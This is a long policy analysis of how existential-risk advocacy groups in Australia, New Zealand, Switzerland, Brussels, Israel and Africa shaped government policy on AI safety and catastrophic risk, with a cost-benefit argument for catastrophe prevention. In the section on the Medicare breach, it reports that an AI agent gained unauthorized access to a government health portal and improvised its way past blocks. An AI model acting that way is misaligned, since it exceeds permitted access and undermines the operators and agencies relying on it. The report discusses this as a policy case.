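The government announced the Australian AI Safety Institute in late November 2025 and planned to open it early the next year (Hill 2025). Ayres and Charlton said in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* that it would assess new AI capabilities, publish research and work with similar institutes abroad. Good Ancestors had described the same three functions to the Senate, although institutes in other countries already had them.

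The National AI Plan doesn't give the institute power to fine a company, demand access to a model or delay a release. The ministers said that the institute would have the capability "to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law", but under the plan it will do this by advising existing regulators. It can also recommend changes to the law.

Money is another limit. The ADM+S Centre's *Red warning light* compares the budgets of similar institutes. Britain allocated about A$460 million in its 2025 spending review, Singapore spends about A$11 million a year, and Canada has set aside about A$50 million over five years. OpenAI spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025, well over 2,000 times Canada's annual amount. Participants at an Australian AI safety forum strongly supported a much larger budget for Australia's institute.

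Of the government's decisions before the Medicare breach, creating the institute is the one Good Ancestors is most likely to have influenced. The group had repeatedly asked for an institute since 2024 and had offered a design, and no emergency forced the government to act in November 2025. But Australia had already signed the Seoul Declaration on AI safety, and in August 2025 it was the only signatory without an institute, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New GPT-5 Launch Exposes Australia's AI Safety Deficit*. Sadler said then that the government had "its head in the sand". Ayres later credited Husic's work for the institute. The government would probably have created one eventually to keep up with its allies, but the campaign may have made it happen sooner.

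### Data centres and a new committee

By July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had announced national AI standards and a new Office of AI in his own department, which Information Age called a "significant policy pivot". *AI in Australia's interests*, by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, described the standards as mainly about data centres. Large centres would have to pay for their own new power supply and use water efficiently. The government also promised to protect artists and journalists from companies that train AI on their work. It expected to legislate the standards in early 2027.

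Albanese had accepted the case for binding AI law, but mainly to deal with electricity, water and copyright. In his announcement, he briefly mentioned safety requirements but did not say how the government would test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities.

On 20 August both houses of parliament set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. The Coalition had proposed it, as Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026) note in *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, and the government agreed. Two years earlier, Coalition senators had stressed the danger that rules would limit AI's opportunities. Now their colleagues were talking about "moral, strategic and economic challenges", so Labor had less reason to fear attacks from the right if it regulated AI.

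The committee's remit covers 13 areas, including national security, productivity, copyright and whether existing laws are adequate. Submissions were due by 14 September and the final report by 30 November. A petition on GetUp, a campaigning site, objected that Labor and the Coalition dominated the committee. In October the computer scientist Toby Walsh wrote that members should have asked Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, harder questions. When Walsh later appeared before the committee, the deputy chair demanded to know why he hadn't supplied those questions, according to Brookes (2026) in *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*.

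### The Medicare breach and the November mandates

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government didn't find out for about three months, and the warning went to a generic inbox. Chetan Arora, a software engineer at Monash University quoted in The AIMN's *Monash experts* (2026), said that the agent had a vague goal and no firm instruction to stop, and that it improvised when it was blocked.

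The government ordered a rapid review in September and published its 18 recommendations on 10 November. The review recommended that the government consider making AI companies report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour (behaviour that departs from what the developer intended), and consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules. Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). On the same day he promised new safety and security standards for every frontier AI company operating in Australia, and a regulator to enforce them.

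Good Ancestors had asked for several of these measures on 30 April, before the breach. The Department of Home Affairs was consulting on broader powers for ministers to restrict risky suppliers of critical infrastructure. Good Ancestors' *AI Transparency and Incident Reporting to Support Ministerial Directions Powers* (2026) supported those powers but argued that a minister couldn't use them well without information about the AI models. One developer's model might be running in the energy, water, communications and transport systems at the same time, so a single hidden fault could damage all of them within hours.

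The group compared AI incident reporting to aviation, where operators must report accidents and serious incidents to a national safety bureau. It also wanted developers to publish what they knew about each model's capabilities and weaknesses. The safety institute could then check those statements instead of assessing each model from scratch.

| Subject | Good Ancestors, April 2026 | Albanese's mandates, November 2026 |
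|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Reporting by AI companies, perhaps voluntary at first and mandatory later | Rapid, mandatory notification |
| Transparency | Published safety frameworks, model descriptions and test results | Continuing disclosure of safety and security frameworks |
| Outside testing | Enough information for independent experts to test developers' claims | Companies must allow independent evaluation |
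| Security | No detailed request | Controls at every stage of development and deployment |
| Enforcement | Ministers can restrict risky suppliers of critical infrastructure | A new regulator can impose significant penalties |

The government's response closely matches what Good Ancestors asked for on the first three subjects, and on incidents it goes further than the group's cautious first step. The mandates also fit the group's 2024 advice to concentrate on frontier developers. But Albanese has only announced them. On the five-step scale, they will count as adopted only if they become law, and as implemented only if foreign companies comply.

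The mandates would probably have shortened the three-month delay after the Medicare breach, but they might not have prevented the breach itself. Arora wants companies to document what each agent may do unsupervised, and to make the agent stop and report back whenever a system denies it access. His colleague Geoff Webb wants the law to state that creators and deployers are responsible for what their systems do. Good Ancestors asked for something similar in 2023 and 2024, but the measures Albanese announced still don't cover liability.

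### What changed the government's mind?

The breach best explains the timing. In July the government was planning rules for data centres, and in November, two months after learning of the breach, it promised a regulator for frontier AI. White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, describes the new rules as the government's response to the incident. The joint committee is a less likely cause, since its final report wasn't due until nearly three weeks after the announcement. Ministers may still have learned from its hearings that both main parties would accept regulation.

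Other events made the decision easier. In September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and stronger safeguards, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly backed parts of the proposal. It would have been awkward for their companies to denounce a safety regulator a few weeks later. SBS News reported that the debate had reached Australian political leaders. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) also mentions a series of hacking incidents involving Anthropic and OpenAI, so ministers could not treat the Medicare case as an isolated incident.

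None of this determined the content of the rules, since a government could have responded to a break-in by improving the security of its own websites. Albanese chose independent evaluation, disclosure and incident reporting, which were already familiar elsewhere. Good Ancestors cited the EU's AI Act and a Californian law as precedents for incident reporting. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, came out eight days after Albanese's announcement and similarly lists access to models, independent verification and mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in British rules.

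Good Ancestors may have helped by explaining these ideas to Australian officials before they needed them. A department that has to write a policy in two months will use what it already understands, and the group had sent Home Affairs a short, specific proposal in April. This is plausible, but the rules would probably look much the same if officials had copied them from the European Union or California. A citation in the rapid review, or an account from somebody who worked on it, would be clear evidence of the group's influence.

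### Different priorities

The main disagreement with Good Ancestors was over what to do first. In October 2026, local technology companies and AI experts told a Senate committee that Australia should build its own AI instead of relying on American companies that train their models there. Hendry (2026) reports in *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra* that they were willing to bypass free trade agreements to win government contracts for local firms. Good Ancestors also wanted investment in computing power. But a country that builds its own frontier models adds another developer to regulate, and a government that has paid for a model may be reluctant to find it unsafe.

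Some large companies accepted part of the safety agenda. An advisory institute is easier for them to welcome than a regulator that can punish them. When the government announced the institute, Microsoft Australia's national security officer said independent expert advice would be critical to good AI rules, The Qldr reported in *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards*.

Digital-rights campaigners wanted much more legislation than Good Ancestors did. In June 2026 Electronic Frontiers Australia (2026) asked for an enforceable human rights act, stronger privacy law, protection for workers, and a veto for local councils over data centres. It also wanted an independent AI regulator and critical infrastructure rules for large AI computing facilities. The two organizations could therefore support some of the same laws. They would disagree if ministers had time for only one bill,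 because a privacy law that stops employers from spying on staff would do little to keep a model under human control, which is the purpose of testing for dangerous capabilities.

The regulator that Albanese promised is closer to that group's proposed "Australian AI Safety Commission" than to anything in Good Ancestors' April submission.

### Recognition and present work

Some officials and politicians consider Good Ancestors a competent source on AI. Senator David Pocock, an independent, cited Sadler's testimony in *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, which he attached to the Senate committee's 2024 report. The industry department's page on the *International AI safety report 2026* (Australian Government) names Good Ancestors Policy among four Australian contributors from civil society and industry. Neither document links the group to a government decision, and the ministers who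 announced the safety institute and the July standards did not mention the group.

The group has continued to send detailed submissions. In August 2025 it wrote to Home Affairs about the next stage of the national cyber security strategy in *Horizon 2* (Good Ancestors, 2025), still asking officials to "acknowledge and address" the risks of AI. After the National AI Plan, it argued in *Extending SOCI Act Coverage to AI Infrastructure* that critical infrastructure law should also cover AI. In April 2026 it described itself as a charity offering evidence-based recommendations for "Australia's biggest challenges", and it was still helping to organize Australians for AI Safety. It is unclear whether it took part in the rapid review or gave evidence to the joint committee.

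## What have similar groups tried in New Zealand, Switzerland, Brussels and Israel?

At least four other groups have promoted similar ideas to governments outside the United States and United Kingdom. Like ORCG and Good Ancestors, one in New Zealand wants a national risk assessment that covers global catastrophes. Pour Demain in Switzerland and the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels advise mainly on new technology. ALTER, in Israel, works on AI and biosecurity, increasingly through the international committees that write technical standards.

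### New Zealand: an island that runs on imported diesel

Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson work with several colleagues on the Aotearoa NZ Catastrophe Resilience Project (NZCat). Boyd runs a charity called Islands for the Future of Humanity, and Wilson is a professor of public health at the University of Otago. In *Submission to the New Zealand Government*, they describe the project as independent, non-partisan research that aims to make the country more resilient to major disasters, but they don't call it longtermist.

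Boyd and Wilson show their concern for humanity's survival more clearly in an article for the effective altruism community. They ask whether a complex technological society could persist on southern islands after a long loss of sunlight, and whether preparing those islands could make a global recovery more likely. The project meets the inclusion test because this is an existential-risk argument. In New Zealand, the case for preparing usually starts with more immediate concerns. A briefing from PHCC, a public health communication centre, mentions the vast number of future lives at stake but suggests that thinking about people already alive may be a more useful first step. The median New Zealander is 37 and will probably live for about another 50 years.

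The University of Otago (2023) reported that Wilson and Boyd had identified five island nations that could probably feed themselves even in an extreme nuclear winter: New Zealand, Australia, Iceland, Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands. But *Risk and resilience in the face of global catastrophe* (2023), a notice of a study that Wilson led, adds that New Zealand would have spare food only if it solved its fuel and transport problems. The country imports nearly all its engine fuel. According to Adapt Research, Boyd's company, it burns more than 3.7 billion litres of diesel a year and has 21 days' supply on shore, or about 210 million litres. Argentina could avoid famine mainly by giving people the crops it now feeds to animals, but New Zealand would also have to keep its tractors and trucks running after fuel imports stopped.

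In 2023, Adapt Research published NZCat's main report, a 118-page study of nuclear war, isolation from trade and other global risks. The team interviewed experts about a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere and discussed the findings in a public webinar. The report's most urgent recommendation was a national risk assessment that explicitly includes global catastrophes. The next was a new national fuel plan, which would calculate the fuel needs of farming and other critical sectors and explain how to meet them. *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance*, a later article (Boyd and Wilson, 2025), suggested minimum fuel reserves for those sectors and biofuel from canola, tallow or wood.

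The researchers also want the public to see what the government knows. RNZ (2022), the public broadcaster, reported that New Zealanders couldn't find out whether a national plan for nuclear war existed, because that information was classified. Boyd and Wilson asked for a detailed public risk register and for an independent parliamentary commissioner or chief risk officer, who could keep checking whether ministries had prepared even after a change of government. In a survey that the University of Otago publicized, 60% of respondents favoured a dedicated commission or agency on extreme risks. That makes such a body somewhat easier for politicians to support, but the survey doesn't show how much voters would pay for it.

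The government gave its fullest response in a briefing on long-term resilience. Officials released a draft in August 2025, and Boyd and Wilson sent a critical submission. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet and the Ministry for the Environment published the final version in November as *Building New Zealand’s Long-term Resilience to Hazards* (2025). Boyd and Wilson compared the two versions in *Substantial progress on national resilience briefing* (2026) and praised the officials.

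| What Boyd and Wilson wanted in 2025 | What the final briefing contains |
|---|---|
| A detailed public risk register | A list of 14 hazards and 11 security threats with short descriptions, but no likelihoods, scenarios or plans |
| Global catastrophes, including nuclear war | Six selected hazards, with a new passage on eruptions as large as Tambora's in 1815; no analysis of armed conflict |
| Attention to sources of resilience | A new section on institutions, science, cooperation, trust and geography |
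| Backup systems for food, water, energy and transport | Access to food, shelter, water and electricity as part of resilience, but no full backup plan |
| Public debate about what to protect and who pays | Support for deliberative democracy, with a citizens' assembly on Auckland's water as an example |
| An independent commissioner or chief risk officer | No such office |

This comparison is better evidence of influence than most of these groups can offer, because several gaps the researchers had pointed out disappeared within three months. But other people also commented on the draft. The briefing cites a paper in a geology journal for its passage on Tambora, and neither Boyd nor Wilson appears in its first 45 references. The register was not new either, since PHCC had already criticized a public version for omitting nuclear war by the time it reviewed the draft. A parliamentary committee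 examined the briefing in February 2026, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, but such briefings are not government policy. On the five-step scale, the project improved officials' understanding, or at least their account of the problem, but did not win adoption.

A register needs numbers so that readers can compare risks, as the briefing's own figures illustrate. Officials expect a highly infectious and virulent pandemic about once in 200 years, and without mitigation it could kill 375,000 to 450,000 people, an average of roughly 2,000 deaths a year. A one-in-500-year tsunami could kill 33,000, or 66 a year. The pandemic is therefore about 30 times as deadly on average, but a reader of the register would see both risks listed without these numbers.

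In 2026 a conflict in the Middle East disrupted fuel shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. Scoop's *Hormuz Crisis Is A Symptom, Not Story*, a press release from that May, quotes Boyd as saying that his team had published on the fuel problem in 2023 and that the foreign ministry had modelled "this exact scenario" in July 2025. If so, officials understood the danger but lacked a decision to act on it. The government's business ministry had at least sought specialists to study the country's fuel needs up to 2035, but the resilience briefing mentions liquid fuel only in a phrase in its annex.

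The crisis strengthened the case for storing fuel, but it did not prove the argument about nuclear war, which could stop far more trade for much longer. As with Argentina's crops, the government can decide itself how much diesel to store, and the diesel would also be useful in much smaller emergencies.

### Switzerland: a seat beside the lawmakers

Pour Demain ("for tomorrow") is a Swiss think tank that concentrates on AI. Its main documented request to the federal authorities was that they monitor the technology. It developed the proposal with Reatch, a scientific think tank that works to bring research into politics, in a workshop during parliament's summer session of 2022. Members of the National Council (the lower house), civil servants, researchers and business representatives also helped develop it.

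They argued in their white paper that AI could improve medical diagnoses and otherwise serve the common good, but could also harm people and property. Monitoring is a modest remedy because it bans nothing. A government needs to know where people use AI before it can judge which uses require rules, but monitoring protects people only if someone acts on the findings.

Pour Demain later looked at AI in energy and health care, two sectors where failures could be especially serious. For *Navigating the AI Landscape in Switzerland*, its staff interviewed experts from 38 organizations. The experts were unsure who would be liable for automated decisions and how to use AI securely and fairly. They also lacked the evaluation schemes and certificates that are common for other technologies in their industries. This evidence is useful to a ministry because it comes from people who run hospitals and power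 systems, not only from people who already worry about AI.

The federal government has since taken a step that resembles the 2022 proposal. The National Cyber Security Centre says it will regularly collect and assess information on current and planned AI projects, and that the annual report on the national cyber strategy will include a chapter on AI. This covers only AI in cybersecurity, which is much narrower than AI in Switzerland as a whole. The announcement doesn't mention Pour Demain, and cybersecurity officials had their own reasons to follow AI.

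It is unclear whether Pour Demain meets the inclusion test, because its AI papers argue from present benefits and harms and don't describe the group as longtermist or suggest that it was founded because of existential risk. It belongs in this comparison mainly because of the subjects it works on and its partners.

The Swiss case shows how easily a small group can reach decision-makers in a small political system. Pour Demain helped draft a proposal at an in-person workshop with some of the lawmakers and civil servants who would have to consider it, whereas Good Ancestors mostly sent its ideas to Australian officials in writing. The Swiss participants could raise practical objections before publication, though taking part in a workshop doesn't commit anyone to vote for the result.

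### Brussels: a larger group near the lawmakers

Two Dutch entrepreneurs, Steven Schuurman and Laurens de Groot, came up with the idea for the International Center for Future Generations in 2021. It opened an office in Rotterdam in 2022 and moved its headquarters to Brussels in September 2023, according to Devex's *International Center for Future Generations (ICFG)*. It then shortened its name to the Centre for Future Generations. By late 2024 it had almost 40 experts and fellows and had published more than 50 pieces of analysis and commentary within a year, according to its *Introducing CFG*.

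The Centre for Future Generations meets the inclusion test because its founders wanted public oversight of powerful technologies for the benefit of "both present and future generations", and it lists "intergenerational equity" among its commitments. It describes its staff as researchers, scientists and policy experts who want new technology to serve humanity, and doesn't present itself as longtermist. This makes it much easier for the group to introduce itself in Brussels.

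The Centre for Future Generations mainly asks EU institutions to anticipate what new technologies will do and govern them early. For example, the EU wants to become a faster and easier place to develop biotechnology. In *Priorities to uphold European biosecurity in 2025*, the Centre, Pour Demain, RAND Europe and two other organizations argued that the EU would have to pay more attention to biosecurity to protect those gains. The Centre also held a workshop on biosecurity and competitiveness and answered the consultation on a European Biotech Act, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

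Linking safety to competitiveness suits officials whose main task is economic growth, but the two can conflict. A company that checks every order for synthetic DNA has higher costs than a rival that doesn't. An EU-wide rule would remove that disadvantage inside Europe, because every seller there would have to pay for checks, but not in markets where foreign rivals face no such rule. It is unclear whether the European Commission used the briefing or the consultation response.

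The Centre for Future Generations also sent the Commission a submission on how to build concern for future generations into EU policymaking, while officials were preparing the Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness. The strategy's emphasis on foresight fits the group's aims, but the Commission had decided to write the strategy before it received the submission, so the submission could have influenced only its contents.

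The group also works on cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, particularly the risk that somebody might do this without agreed rules. The Finnish-funded report of 2017 had raised the same subject. Few governments have to decide about it now, so an organization with a large staff can prepare before there is a crisis, while smaller groups have to limit themselves to fewer subjects.

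A group headquartered in Brussels can meet the same officials throughout the years it takes to write and apply a law, but it competes with many other lobbyists. ORCG's best chance to influence EU policy, by contrast, ended with Spain's Council presidency. Peers named the Centre one of 100 think tanks to watch in 2025, which is a sign of its reputation but doesn't show that it has changed policy.

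David Manheim, who founded the Israeli group, chose a less crowded place to work.

### Israel: technical standards and a war

The Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER) clearly meets the inclusion test and states its purpose more openly than the other three groups. When it launched, ALTER (2022) said it would build an academic and policy focus in Israel on preventing catastrophic and existential risks and on "improving the trajectory of humanity for the long-term future".

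In biosecurity, ALTER wants Israel to adapt its laws to the possibility that AI will help people misuse biology. Manheim spoke on the subject at the annual seminar of the Health Ministry's council for regulating research on disease agents, and ALTER (2026) reports useful conversations afterwards about updating the rules. Much of that work then stopped because of the war, which drew attention away from new biosecurity rules. By contrast, crises had made officials more receptive to the Simon Institute.

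ALTER has also published a proposal for an early-warning system in which laboratories would look for the genetic material of many pathogens at once, instead of testing for one suspected disease. It considers Israel a good place for a trial because the country is small and has advanced health care and expertise in computational genomics. If the trial worked, other countries could copy the system. There is no sign that the government has agreed to run it.

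ALTER's proposal that manufacturers add iodine to salt has moved furthest through the Israeli government. Iodine deficiency can harm children's brain development. ALTER (2023) said the Health Ministry had not made the proposal a priority, and blamed political conditions for part of the delay. Three years later, officials were supposedly finalizing the regulations for public comment. Iodized salt is cheap, familiar and good for people alive today, yet the proposal has still taken years. A law on hypothetical AI-designed pathogens would probably be harder to pass.

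ALTER's work on AI has mostly bypassed the Israeli government. Manheim takes part in an international committee that writes AI standards. These are voluntary but can affect law, because if an AI system injures someone, a court may ask whether the company followed accepted practice, which a published standard helps define. The committee's standard on human oversight is nearly finished. ALTER has argued that oversight requires more than putting a person nominally "in the loop", since someone who can't understand or stop a system doesn't control it.

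ALTER also contributed to a document on the risks of generative AI, and tried to get it to list loss of control, bioterrorism and other global catastrophic risks explicitly. Good Ancestors made the same request of Australian ministers, but a standard could apply to companies in many countries. Manheim also spent much of his time on a project that used the Delphi method to find out where specialists in AI testing agree. In this method, experts answer in rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's answers. The results could give standards committees better evidence than one organization's opinion. The Simon Institute is also interested in working through standards, and sent a speaker to an earlier event on safety standards that ALTER helped to organize.

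ALTER has the least support for its boldest claim about its own influence. It had published a paper calling for boards to set standards for AI audits, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, later proposed a new institution. ALTER reports a 40% probability, estimated by language models, that its paper substantively informed his proposal, directly or indirectly. But language models can't determine what Hassabis read or who advised him, so the estimate is only a guess. A citation, a meeting or an earlier draft would be evidence.

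### Few groups in Africa and Asia

The ILINA Program in Nairobi is the closest African example. It trains Africans in AI safety research, and existential risk is central to its work. ILINA's 2025 topics for research fellows included how to make governments in the Global South "more concerned about the existential risks" of highly capable AI. For a later fellowship, ILINA also invites projects that guide African policymakers. Cecil Abungu, who coordinates the program, has studied traditional African thought on the long-term future, according to CSER's page *Cecil Abungu*. His research could provide a basis for concern about future people that doesn't depend on Oxford philosophy.

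ILINA only partly meets the inclusion test, because it is mainly a research and training programme. Its clearest link to policy is a proposal that Abungu wrote with two people from other organizations, *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025). They asked the Africa AI Council to set up a temporary working group to advise on AI safety, because they expected advanced AI to do disproportionate harm in Africa and wanted the region to have its own experts. It is unclear whether the council responded.

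Other African organizations approach AI safety differently. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) reported that the continent had no dedicated policy centre or research institute for AI safety. That seems to overlook ILINA, unless the claim covers only official institutes. Two months later, the University of Cape Town and a partner opened a hub on AI safety with Canadian and British public money, according to AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025). The hub is a university laboratory, so it falls outside this comparison. The plan in AI4D's *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* starts from human rights and also covers lost jobs, pollution from data centres and electronic waste. A government with few specialists may reasonably want help with those problems before addressing the risk of human extinction.

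In Asia, ALTER is the only group here that clearly meets the test. Concordia AI, which works in China and Singapore, is a possible second. It endorsed INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), as did a biosafety centre at Tianjin University. The endorsement shows that Chinese organizations will publicly support advice on catastrophic misuse of AI, but it does not show why Concordia's founders started the organization. There may be more such groups than the English-language literature suggests, since an organization that wants to persuade officials in Beijing or Tokyo has little reason to write in English.

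## How did local politics shape the language and tactics of each group?

The Simon Institute, ORCG and Good Ancestors worry about many of the same catastrophes, but they describe them differently and approach governments in different ways. Local politics explains much of the difference, particularly in how bluntly each group makes its demands. It explains their choice of subjects less well, because groups in very different countries turned to AI within a few years of one another.

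| | Simon Institute in Geneva | ORCG in Spain and the EU | ORCG in Latin America | Good Ancestors in Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public language | Long-term governance and future generations, then frontier AI | AI risk management | Food security and disaster planning | Existential risk and catastrophic disasters, then AI safety |
| Main reason for action | Countries must cooperate to control global risks | Vague rules would miss the most capable AI models | Plans made now could prevent famine | Rare disasters cause most expected deaths; trusted AI helps the economy |
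| Way in | Diplomats and UN staff | Negotiators, during Spain's Council presidency | Disaster agencies and a planning commission | Public consultations, parliamentary inquiries and an election campaign |
| Demands | Almost none at first; public recommendations since 2023, alongside private advice | Draft legal clauses | A draft chapter for a national plan, and published reports | Long public lists, some addressed to named ministers |

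### Geneva and its many vocabularies

An outside group in Geneva depends on diplomats to invite it back and can't appeal to voters instead. Because UN bodies often decide by consensus, a few offended delegations can delay a text. The group also needs vocabulary that works for UN bodies with very different concerns. A broad phrase such as "longterm governance" suits this setting because almost nobody objects to it.

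Stauffer and Seifert thought a focus on the long-term future was "rare but not off-puttingly exotic". They also expected the institute's name to help them internally, because stating their values openly would help them recognize allies and discourage them from drifting into projects that had little to do with those values. Quiet methods suited their sympathizers inside the UN, the EU and the United States, whose jobs prevented them from supporting an outside group in public.

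The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance was more direct with its own supporters. Its first-year review, written for effective altruists, described a rare chance to "inculcate longtermism and existential risk reduction" in international institutions. The review was public, so the institute wasn't hiding its aims, but a diplomat who knew the institute only as a helpful organizer of workshops might have been surprised.

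### Spain, Brussels and Buenos Aires

Spanish civil protection officials were reluctant to discuss unprecedented catastrophes because they had "no patience for hypotheticals", as Sevilla wrote in a comment on the article by Sevilla, García and Aristizábal. At least one senior official thought Spain could write a plan for solar storms, but only with technical and political coordination across Europe.

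ORCG took a different approach to EU lawmaking. In autumn 2023, negotiators had only weeks to agree on a definition of the most capable AI models, so ORCG gave them clauses to copy and a way to measure training compute. These proposals were explicit but narrow, and a negotiator with no interest in the distant future could use them. An appeal to future generations would have added nothing to a clause about computing power. ORCG kept to this technical approach in 2024, when it joined several working groups on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

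ORCG reached Argentina's government through a commission that prepares scenarios for the national disaster plan, so it had to present nuclear winter as one more scenario. It wrote what Torres and colleagues describe as a chapter on "extreme food catastrophes". It was less restrained with donors. While still called Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, it told them that Argentina's plan would be "the world's first" to include a section on an abrupt loss of sunlight, although the government had not yet adopted any plan.

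As a small foreign nonprofit, ORCG also has to give ministries a reason to listen. It publishes in academic journals partly because it expects a better scholarly reputation to help its "diplomatic relations". It has worked with the regional forums of the UN's disaster office and with the UN's economic commission for Latin America, both of which ministries already know.

### Australia after the fires

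Australian governments often ask for public comments, so a group needs no invitation and risks little by being blunt. Good Ancestors told the Department of Home Affairs that catastrophic hazards should be "the main focus of the Commonwealth's efforts". It asked two ministers by name to write to a third about the tax treatment of charities. It could also call itself a charity for reducing existential risk without losing access, because anyone can respond to a consultation.

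Australians' memories of fires and floods both hindered Good Ancestors and helped it explain its case. The group pointed out that three bushfire disasters (Black Friday, Ash Wednesday and Black Saturday) caused a large share of all the country's bushfire deaths, although hundreds of fires burn every year. It argued that if rare, huge fires cause most bushfire deaths, the same may be true of disasters in general. The argument starts from a pattern familiar to Australian emergency managers, though bushfire deaths can't show how likely a nuclear war is.

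The group also told its readers that familiar hazards such as fires and floods were much less likely to kill them than a famine, a pandemic or a nuclear war. This may sound callous to people whose town has just burned down. Its argument that cleaner indoor air could save many lives during fires was easier to accept, because people already fear such fires. Smoke from the Black Summer fires of 2019–20 may have killed 417 people, while the fires killed 34 directly.

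Good Ancestors says openly that it cares about future generations, but its estimates of expected deaths count only Australians living at the time of each disaster. The estimates therefore give officials a reason to act that doesn't depend on longtermism.

### A calculation without future generations

In *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, Baum (2015) noted that many people care only about the near future, or only about themselves and their communities. Shulman and Thornley later turned this into advice for longtermists in politics. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, they argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all. ORCG published a Spanish translation of the paper in 2023.

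Their argument uses cost-benefit analysis, which compares the cost of a measure with the monetary value of its results. US agencies value safety by looking at how much people pay to slightly reduce their risk of death, or how much extra pay they demand to accept a slightly higher risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a one in 10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $7 million to save one life on average, which is the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses.

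The calculation for the United States has five steps:

1. A global catastrophe, in this paper, kills at least 5 billion people out of fewer than 9 billion. If one happens, each American has at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying.
2. A package of measures would cut the chance of such a catastrophe over the next ten years by at least 0.1 percentage points. It includes prototype vaccines, early detection of new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research, and costs less than $400 billion.
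3. Each American's risk of death therefore falls by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, this saves 181,500 lives on average.
4. At $7 million each, those lives are worth about $1.27 trillion.
5. The benefit may come only after ten years, so the authors reduce it by 7% for each year of delay. This leaves $646 billion, well above the cost.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Their share is worth about $517 billion, so the package would pay for itself even if the government ignored everyone born later.

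The argument depends mostly on the second step. By the same arithmetic, the package would lose money if it cut the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate than 0.1, but they offer no detailed model of how each measure would produce that reduction. They ask readers to imagine many possible versions of the present world and suggest that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. Their starting risk of about 1.85% over ten years comes mainly from Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. A reader who thinks those estimates are ten times too high could easily reject the conclusion.

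A footnote in the paper makes a more cautious case that doesn't depend on such forecasts and uses numbers that a finance ministry can mostly check. One estimate puts the total cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, a yearly chance of 1%, so the government would have to prevent only one in five to achieve that cut.

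Smaller countries would have to redo the calculation. If Australians placed the same value on a life, the 0.1-point cut would be worth about $51 billion to their 26 million people, far less than the package costs. Australia could sensibly share the cost with other countries, or spend much less on plans that mainly protect its own citizens. The figure per person would probably be lower in Argentina, because people with lower incomes can pay less to avoid risk.

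### Does this make longtermism unnecessary?

People probably don't need a theory about unborn people to support most of what these groups ask governments to do, such as making a plan for feeding Argentina, setting up a warning system for new diseases or requiring outside tests of dangerous AI models.

Shulman and Thornley argue that a strong form of longtermism would be an unacceptable basis for public policy. If the loss of all future generations is overwhelmingly bad, almost any sacrifice today is worth a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. A government that followed this reasoning might raise taxes on consumption, cut pensions and medical care, and build underground colonies whose residents never leave, and voters would soon remove it.

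The authors also expect cost-benefit analysis to achieve most of what longtermists want, because the most effective measures are already cheap enough to pass the test, and each further measure reduces risk by less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered germ spreads and, if it does, a 10% chance that it causes an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1%. Safer research that halves the chance of spread cuts the total to 0.5%. Adding a warning system that halves the chance of catastrophe after spread cuts it to 0.25%, half the reduction the system would have achieved alone.

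Cost-benefit analysis still leaves out a lot. Under the 7% discount rule, preventing one death today counts as much as preventing about 870 deaths a century from now. The basic calculation also excludes foreigners, although most of the people Argentina might feed in a nuclear winter live abroad. It gives little weight to refuges, shelters where a small group could survive and later rebuild civilization, because they would save only a tiny share of the people alive today.

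Shulman and Thornley would justify government spending on refuges by counting what citizens would pay for moral reasons. If each American would give $5 a year to protect the long-run future, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on it. Longtermists could try to persuade people to give more, but Shulman and Thornley say they should not push governments, even in private, to go beyond what the public is willing to pay. It is hard to check whether groups that advise officials confidentially meet this standard.

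The choice of reason also changes which risks come first. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5%, but the chance that nuclear war permanently destroys humanity's prospects at only about 0.1%. A government concerned with living citizens would therefore give nuclear war a higher priority than a strong longtermist would. Good Ancestors' estimates for disasters put nuclear war far ahead of pandemics, yet the group now works mostly on AI. Those estimates don't explain its focus, though it may have other good reasons, such as more open consultations.

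A longtermist could object that concern for the future needn't lead to extreme sacrifice. Many people think it would be especially terrible for one generation to end human history, but don't believe that preventing this would justify every sacrifice. That view seems right, and it describes ordinary opinion better than either theory does. But a finance ministry can't use it to calculate how much to spend, as it can with cost-benefit analysis.

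A cost-benefit estimate is most useful where officials already have to produce one. Since the Reagan administration, US agencies have had to compare the costs and benefits of major regulations, and courts have struck down rules when agencies ignored the comparison. Treasury officials conducting a review in Canberra may be open to similar reasoning. Diplomats negotiating a declaration in New York don't have to make this comparison, and appeals to fairness between generations may persuade more of them.

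### How do officials and voters respond?

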